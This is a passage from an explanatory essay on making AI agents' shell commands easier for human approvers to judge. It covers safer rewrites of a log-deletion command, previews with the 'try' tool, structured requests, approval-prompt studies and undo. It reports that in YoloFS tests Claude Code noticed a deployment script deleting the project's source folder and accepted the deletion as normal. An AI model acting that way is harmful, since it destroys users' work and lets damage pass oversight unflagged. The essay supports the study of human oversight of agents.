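In the original, an empty `APP_DIR` would make `cd` try to enter `/logs`, which most machines don't have. When `cd` failed, the semicolon would still let the deletion run in the shell's current folder. With `:?`, Bash prints an error and doesn't start `find`. The rest of the pipeline still runs, but it receives no file names and deletes nothing. The quotes keep a path with spaces as a single argument.

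If the agent knows the value, it can write `/srv/shop/logs` instead, and the reader doesn't have to look anything up.

Next, `find` can do the filtering and pass the names to `rm` itself:

```
find /srv/shop/logs -type f -name '*.log' ! -name '*audit*' -mtime +30 -exec rm -- {} +
```

`-type f` limits the search to ordinary files, and `! -name '*audit*'` excludes those with "audit" in their names. `find` replaces `{}` with the matching files' paths, passing each as a single argument so that spaces don't split it. Without `-r`, `rm` doesn't delete folders. The `--` makes no difference here because every path begins with a slash.

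This version deletes `old orders.log` and leaves the invoices alone. It still deletes `Audit-eu.log`, because `-name` also distinguishes capitals. The agent can expose that mistake by listing the files first, with `-print` in place of `-exec rm -- {} +`:

```
/srv/shop/logs/Audit-eu.log
/srv/shop/logs/api-may.log
/srv/shop/logs/old orders.log
```

A user who wants to keep the audit logs can see the problem here without knowing how `find` treats capitals. The agent can then ask for the deletion in a separate request that contains no variable, wildcard or pipeline:

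```
rm -- /srv/shop/logs/api-may.log '/srv/shop/logs/old orders.log'
```

| Change | Misreading it removes | Mistake a reader can still make |
|---|---|---|
| `"${APP_DIR:?}/logs"` instead of `cd` | Assuming that the search runs in the logs folder | Assuming that `APP_DIR` holds the right path |
| Path written out | Guessing the variable's value | Not noticing that this is the live shop and not a test copy |
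| `find` filters and passes on the names | Overlooking a split name or a deleted folder | Thinking that `*audit*` covers `Audit-eu.log` |
| `--` before file names | Overlooking a file name that acts as an option | Misjudging which files the command will receive |
| Listing before deleting | Expecting the pattern to match other files | Overlooking files that the pattern missed |
| One deletion, with the files named | Losing track of which step deletes what | Not knowing that someone still needs a file |

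A list of the files a command will delete doesn't show the files it should have matched but missed. If the shop compresses its older logs, for example, `*.log` won't match `api-april.log.gz`, so that file won't be deleted. The age limit is also slightly misleading, because `find` counts in whole days and ignores the remainder, so `-mtime +30` matches files that are at least 31 days old.

The later versions should be easier to judge because they depend on fewer rules and less hidden information, but no published experiment seems to have compared how accurately readers judge versions like these.

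### Where an `echo` preview goes wrong

Putting `echo` in front of the shop line, as some ShellVis participants did with dangerous commands, would run the deletion for real:

```
echo cd $APP_DIR/logs; find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 | grep -v audit | xargs rm -rf
```

If a line starts with `echo cd /srv/shop/logs;`, the semicolon ends the `echo` command. Bash prints `cd /srv/shop/logs` instead of running it, stays in the current folder, and deletes old log files there. To print the `rm` command without running it, `echo` has to go directly before `rm`, as in `xargs echo rm -rf`.

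Even then, the output doesn't show that `xargs` has split `old orders.log` into two arguments. If `printf '<%s>\n'` replaces `rm -rf`, the command prints each argument on its own line in angle brackets, which makes the split visible.

Redirections also take effect during an `echo` preview, so `echo sort f > f` replaces the contents of `f` with the words "sort f". If the command starts another program, `echo` shows only how that program would be called, so `echo make clean` just prints `make clean`.

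Some programs have a built-in dry-run option. `git clean -n`, for example, lists the files that `git clean` would remove. The accuracy of these options depends on how each program implements them. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dry run of `rsync`, a program for copying files, left some changes out of its log file.

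### Running the command on a temporary layer

Lamprou and colleagues built a more general tool for Linux called `try`. It runs the real command but holds back its changes to files:

1. `try` puts an empty layer over the computer's existing folders. The command can normally read the user's files as usual.
2. If the command changes an existing file, the system copies the file into the layer and changes the copy. If it deletes a file, the system adds a marker that hides the original.
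3. When the command finishes, `try` lists the changes and asks whether to apply them. The user can accept all of them, some of them or none.

In one example, a language model writes a script to clean up the folder that contains it. The script finds its own location with `${0%/*}`, the same expression that failed in Steam's script, so it can delete everything the user has permission to delete. Under `try`, the user sees `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)` and can refuse the changes without knowing what the expression means.

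For the shop line, the user would have to save the whole line in a file, such as `clean.sh`, and run `try bash clean.sh`, because typing `try` in front of the line would cover only the `cd`, as with `echo`. `APP_DIR` would also have to be available to the new Bash process, or the preview would run with an empty variable. The list of changes would include the folder `old`, which should surprise anyone who expected only log files to be deleted.

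The researchers' colleagues and students who used `try` in this way often discarded changes when the list was longer than they expected, for example when `chmod +x *`, which marks files as runnable programs, had affected every file in a folder. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody counted how many bad changes people accepted.

Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of changes can overwhelm a user. They offer an add-on in which a language model summarizes the changes, but the user then has to trust the summary. Even a correct list can be confusing, because `try` reports a renamed file as one deletion and one creation.

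Wu and colleagues used `make clean` to show that identical command text can have different effects. They also found that models acting as approvers made fewer errors when they were shown a command's observed effects than when they read only its text. They didn't test human approvers, so the result doesn't show how much people would benefit.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, tested a similar idea on agents. Their system, YoloFS, shows the agent what each command changed and keeps the changes provisional until the user reviews them. In 11 tasks, a routine-looking command did unwanted damage. Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it identified the changes but treated them as normal. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder, and Claude Code noted the deletion but accepted it as part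 of deployment. People could make the same mistake even with an accurate list of changes.

### What previews miss

A preview that holds back file changes still lets a command send an email or a request to another computer. If someone runs `try ssh server 'rm -r cache'` with the network on, the server deletes its `cache` folder during the preview, and refusing the changes afterward doesn't bring it back. `try` can switch the network off, but a command that has to download something may then fail before it reaches the part the user wanted to see.

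Horowitz and Heer explain that a tool can simulate changes to local files but can't predict how an arbitrary remote computer will respond. They suggest, but haven't tested, pausing at each network request so that the user can allow it, stop the script, or type in a likely reply and let the script continue.

The files may also change between the preview and the real run. If the user lists the old logs on Monday and runs the `find` deletion on Tuesday, another file may have passed the age limit and be deleted too. Naming the files in the `rm` command prevents that extra deletion, but a program could still have added entries to `api-may.log` after the user looked at the list.

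`try` can avoid a second run by applying the changes it has already recorded. But it replaces whole files, so if someone edits one of them while the user is reading the list, applying the changes could overwrite the edit.

### A request that names the files

An agent could also fill in the fixed fields of a structured request instead of writing shell code. For example, it could ask to delete 14 files, giving the full path of each. After approval, the program that runs the agent would delete exactly those files.

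| Question | Dense shell line | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Which files will go? | The reader works it out from variables, patterns and the folder's contents | The request lists them |
| Where will the command run? | It depends on whether `cd` succeeds | It doesn't matter, because the paths are complete |
| Can a space split a name? | Yes, with `xargs` | No, because each path is a separate item |
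| What happens if one step fails? | It depends on the operators | The program can follow one fixed rule, such as stopping |
| Does the user want these files deleted? | The reader has to judge | The reader has to judge |

The list has this advantage only if the program that deletes the files produces it, or at least uses the same list. If the agent writes "delete 14 old logs" above an ordinary shell command, that description may be wrong.

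A shell line can express a rule, such as "delete logs older than a month", that works on folders the agent has never seen and can run again every night. A list of 14 files works for only one deletion, and longer lists are hard to review, since few people would check 1,400 paths. The program could show a count for each folder instead, but a reader could easily miss one important file because the count doesn't name it.

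Agents have some structured tools for reading, searching and editing files. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents and found that these tools cover a fixed set of operations, so the agents use the shell for everything else. Only Cursor's tool list included one named for deleting files.

Agents also use the shell for jobs that a simple structured request could describe. In one test, Codex had to replace a word in a file. It asked to run a command that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched for the old and new words. The longest command it wrote in these tests had 330 characters. A structured request would need only the file's path, the old word and the new one.

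Replacing the shell entirely would be impractical because programmers constantly need new combinations of programs. It makes more sense to replace the shell commands for deleting, moving and overwriting files, since a few fixed operations cover most cases and mistakes can do serious damage.

### Tests with people

No published experiment seems to have compared how many harmful shell commands people approve when the commands are shown in different forms. The closest study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), tested approval prompts for email, online documents and purchasing.

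An approver can misjudge a shell command that uses a variable from an earlier step if they don't know how the variable was set. In a similar example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent builds a file from the full invoice data and asks to send that. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

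The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
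| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the statement for the invoice example was that the attachment came from the raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It didn't identify this as a violation, so the reader still had to compare the statement with the instructions.

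People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. Approvals of safe requests fell much less, so people weren't simply refusing everything. The benefit of the consequence statement is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

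Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a developer would normally meet, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. All the consequence statements were correct, and Hossain and colleagues say a further study should test whether people notice wrong ones.

These results make it plausible that showing a shell command's expanded arguments and the files it affects would help people judge it. They suggest that people would still make many errors even with a good display, since those using the best version approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Yan's participants also approved actions that nobody had asked for, even after reading plain descriptions of them.

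### More prompts and more time

Developers already approve many requests without reading them closely, and splitting one command into five could make that worse. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write.

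But commands can be written better without adding prompts. Quoting a variable or writing out a path adds none, and listing files may not either, because Claude Code normally runs a `find` search like the one above without asking. In the shop example, the user would then see only the prompt for the deletion.

Another option is to replace many prompts with one review at the end. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. But a program stood in for the user and allowed every request, so Zhong and colleagues measured how often the agent asked and did not test how well people would have answered. A tired user could skim the final review, just as they could skim separate prompts.

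Little of the extra time comes from the computer. For five commands with their own dry-run option, `try` took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for the built-in option. Five scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under `try` as without it.

The reader's time matters more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence statement than with the short description. At the 200 prompts a day assumed earlier, that would add about 56 minutes a day. Showing a preview only for prompts that involve deleting or overwriting files would add less than 3 minutes if there were 10 of them a day.

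People seem to want this kind of selectivity. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone was unhappy that the agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who wanted no interruptions during file searches still wanted to confirm before the agent sent an email. *Assistant or Actor?* also points out that an agent can't easily preview every step when later steps depend on earlier results.

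### Undo instead of reading

Undo and backups still work when the reader misses a mistake in the command. For an ordinary file deletion, a reliable way to restore the files probably protects the user better than a more readable prompt.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about agents misusing files, including security flaws that hadn't yet harmed anyone. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about disasters than about a file they restored in a minute.

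*NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, would record each command's file changes in a separate layer, so the user could keep working and undo a command much later. The shell would delete the oldest layers only when the disk filled up.

Undo can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so those actions still need a check beforehand. Undo also works only if someone notices the damage before the old copy is gone. In about 10% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the problem, the user noticed it only later.

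Backups have similar limits. One ShellVis participant recommended always making them but found it annoying and easy to forget. They also have to be somewhere the command can't reach, unlike keyvin's external drive.
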